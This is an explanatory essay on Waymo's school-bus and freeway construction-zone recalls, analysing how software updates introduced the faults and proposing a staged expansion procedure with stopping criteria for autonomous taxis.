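In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and wait until the lights go off. A version of Waymo's software released on 20 August 2025 stopped for these buses but sometimes set off again too early. According to Waymo's explanation in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software already had a feature that moved the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted other road users' intentions. As a result, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as blocking it, and the car would drive on.

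The condition was plainly on Waymo's list. The failure occurred because a change to one part of the software altered the effect of another. To reveal the fault, a test of this release would have had to continue until the bus switched off its lights, because a test that ended once the car had stopped would have recorded a pass. The filing doesn't describe Waymo's tests before release, so it is unclear whether they lacked such a case or included one that didn't reveal the fault.

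On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring recorded the first known case of one of its vehicles driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports, according to its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated the fleet between 5 and 17 November. Waymo counted 12 citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions. The recall, filed on 10 December, covered 3,067 vehicles.

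The filing mentions no restriction on driving near schools while the engineers worked on the update, whereas Waymo restricted driving on the same day after the flood. The school district in Austin documented 19 violations. A letter citing them asked Waymo to stop operating at certain times, and Topka, who directs NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo whether it had done so.

This failure arrived with an update, so approval before launch might not have prevented it. UN Regulation 156 requires carmakers to check whether an update affects an approved vehicle, but that check still depends on their own tests.

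The violations continued after the repair. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the US transport accident investigator, describes one in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered no, and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, and there was no crash.

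This time the car sent a remote assistant the right question and received a wrong answer, so better prediction of the bus's movements would not have helped. A developer can measure how often assistants answer incorrectly by sending them recorded scenes with known answers. Where a mistake could be serious, such as beside a school bus, the developer could also require two people to agree before the car moves.

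On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the repair worked. Most of the reported incidents had occurred after 17 November 2025, when Waymo finished the repair. A repair that dealt with every cause should have left very few incidents. The count doesn't show that the cars became worse, though, because the faulty release had been in wide use for only about two months before the repair, while nearly a year passed after it. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents.

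The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) quotes Waymo as saying it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March 2026. This evidence is encouraging but incomplete, because the first event Waymo found had not led to a citation, and the months since March include the summer holidays, when few school buses run. A rate of violations per encounter with a stopped bus would be more informative.

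### Closed lanes on freeways

Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in different ways in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. In Phoenix, one car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove into planned construction zones past ramp closure signs they had failed to recognise. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had taken steps to improve the cars' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closure and into lanes under construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, as it reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026).

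Waymo says the defect arose because some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and others gave too much priority to avoiding different hazards on the freeway. Construction was not an obscure condition, and road authorities had planned the Phoenix closures in advance. Tests may have lacked realistic closures or used too few layouts, but this is unclear from the filing. The measures taken after Phoenix did not prevent the Bay Area failures a month later.

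The recall covered 3,871 vehicles, all of which received new software between 16 and 29 June. The software improves recognition of construction zones, gives them higher priority and slows the car when it detects that it may be in one. Waymo also gave remote assistants more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. Slowing the car and helping it remotely are valuable because they can reduce the danger after the car has missed the signs.

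A developer that looked only at crashes would have missed all six events in Phoenix. At the time of the recall, federal data listed only four incidents involving Waymo cars on or near Phoenix freeways, none of them in a construction zone, according to the Arizona Daily Star's *Waymo merges back onto Phoenix freeways after software fix*.

Waymo began resuming freeway operations on 25 June. It readmitted riders in Phoenix on 29 July, with San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Miami to follow. Returning in stages limits the harm if the repair is incomplete. Judging whether the repair worked requires knowing how many closures the cars have encountered since then and how many they entered.

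### Expanding to a new place in stages

These failures suggest a procedure for introducing the taxi to a new city, with limits that the developer sets before the first drive:

1. Compare the city with the written ODD. Ask the road authority, schools, emergency services and local drivers what a newcomer would get wrong, such as streets that flood or unusual closure signs. Add these to the test list and run the tests.
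2. Have people drive the cars while the software runs without controlling them. Record the situations in which it would have acted differently from the driver, and estimate how often new types of object still appear. Reserve some streets for a final test.
3. Let the software drive with a trained person ready to take over. Replay each takeover in simulation to find out what would probably have happened without it.
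4. Remove the driver, but carry no passengers. Start with a few cars on slow roads in dry daylight.
5. Admit passengers, then add night, rain and faster roads one at a time. If failures increase, the developer will have a better idea why.

The car should move to the next stage only after it has met the relevant conditions often enough. Suppose 20 cars each drive 200 kilometres a day. After 75 days, they have covered 300,000 kilometres, and if they have had no serious failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is one per 100,000 kilometres. But if those days fall in the summer holidays, the cars may not have met any school buses. The developer could therefore also require 300 encounters with stopped school buses and no violations, which would put the upper limit on the failure rate in those encounters at about 1%. Floods are too rare for such a count, so the developer needs to test for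 them on a track and should keep the car off the road in heavy rain until it has passed.

The developer also needs criteria for stopping, for example:

| Observation | Response |
|---|---|
| A car enters impassable water, passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed lane | Exclude that condition in every city the same day |
| A crash injures someone, and an attentive driver would probably have avoided it | Suspend driverless service until engineers know the cause |
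| Hard braking, blocked lanes or requests for help rise by more than chance would explain | Return to the previous stage |
| A car meets a hazard that isn't on the test list | Stop expanding until engineers have assessed and tested it |
| Remote assistants can't keep up in a load test | Add no more cars |

A single event can justify excluding a condition, even if human drivers make the same mistake, as five did when they drove past the same school bus in Austin. Every car with the same software may repeat an error, whereas one person's mistake is weak evidence of how the next person will drive. In Phoenix, Waymo's safety committee began its review nine days after the first car entered a construction zone, and by then five more cars had done the same. If Waymo had noticed the first event at once, a one-event rule could have prevented the others.

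An exclusion works only if the operator can tell when the condition is present. After the Atlanta incident, Waymo could not rely on weather warnings to keep its cars out of floods, and it suspended all service in four cities. The developer should rehearse suspending service, because cars that stop where they are can block the streets, as they did during the San Francisco power cut.

Before restarting, engineers should identify the cause and check the repair as they would after any retraining. They can then return a few cars to one city. Somebody who isn't responsible for meeting the launch date should make the decision.

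The same caution applies to every software update. Suppose a new version drives past 5% of the stopped school buses it encounters. If a small group of cars receives it first, there is a more than 99% chance that those cars will pass at least one stopped bus in 100 independent encounters. The developer can then withdraw the update before the rest of the fleet receives it, if someone reviews the recordings of those encounters without waiting for a traffic citation.
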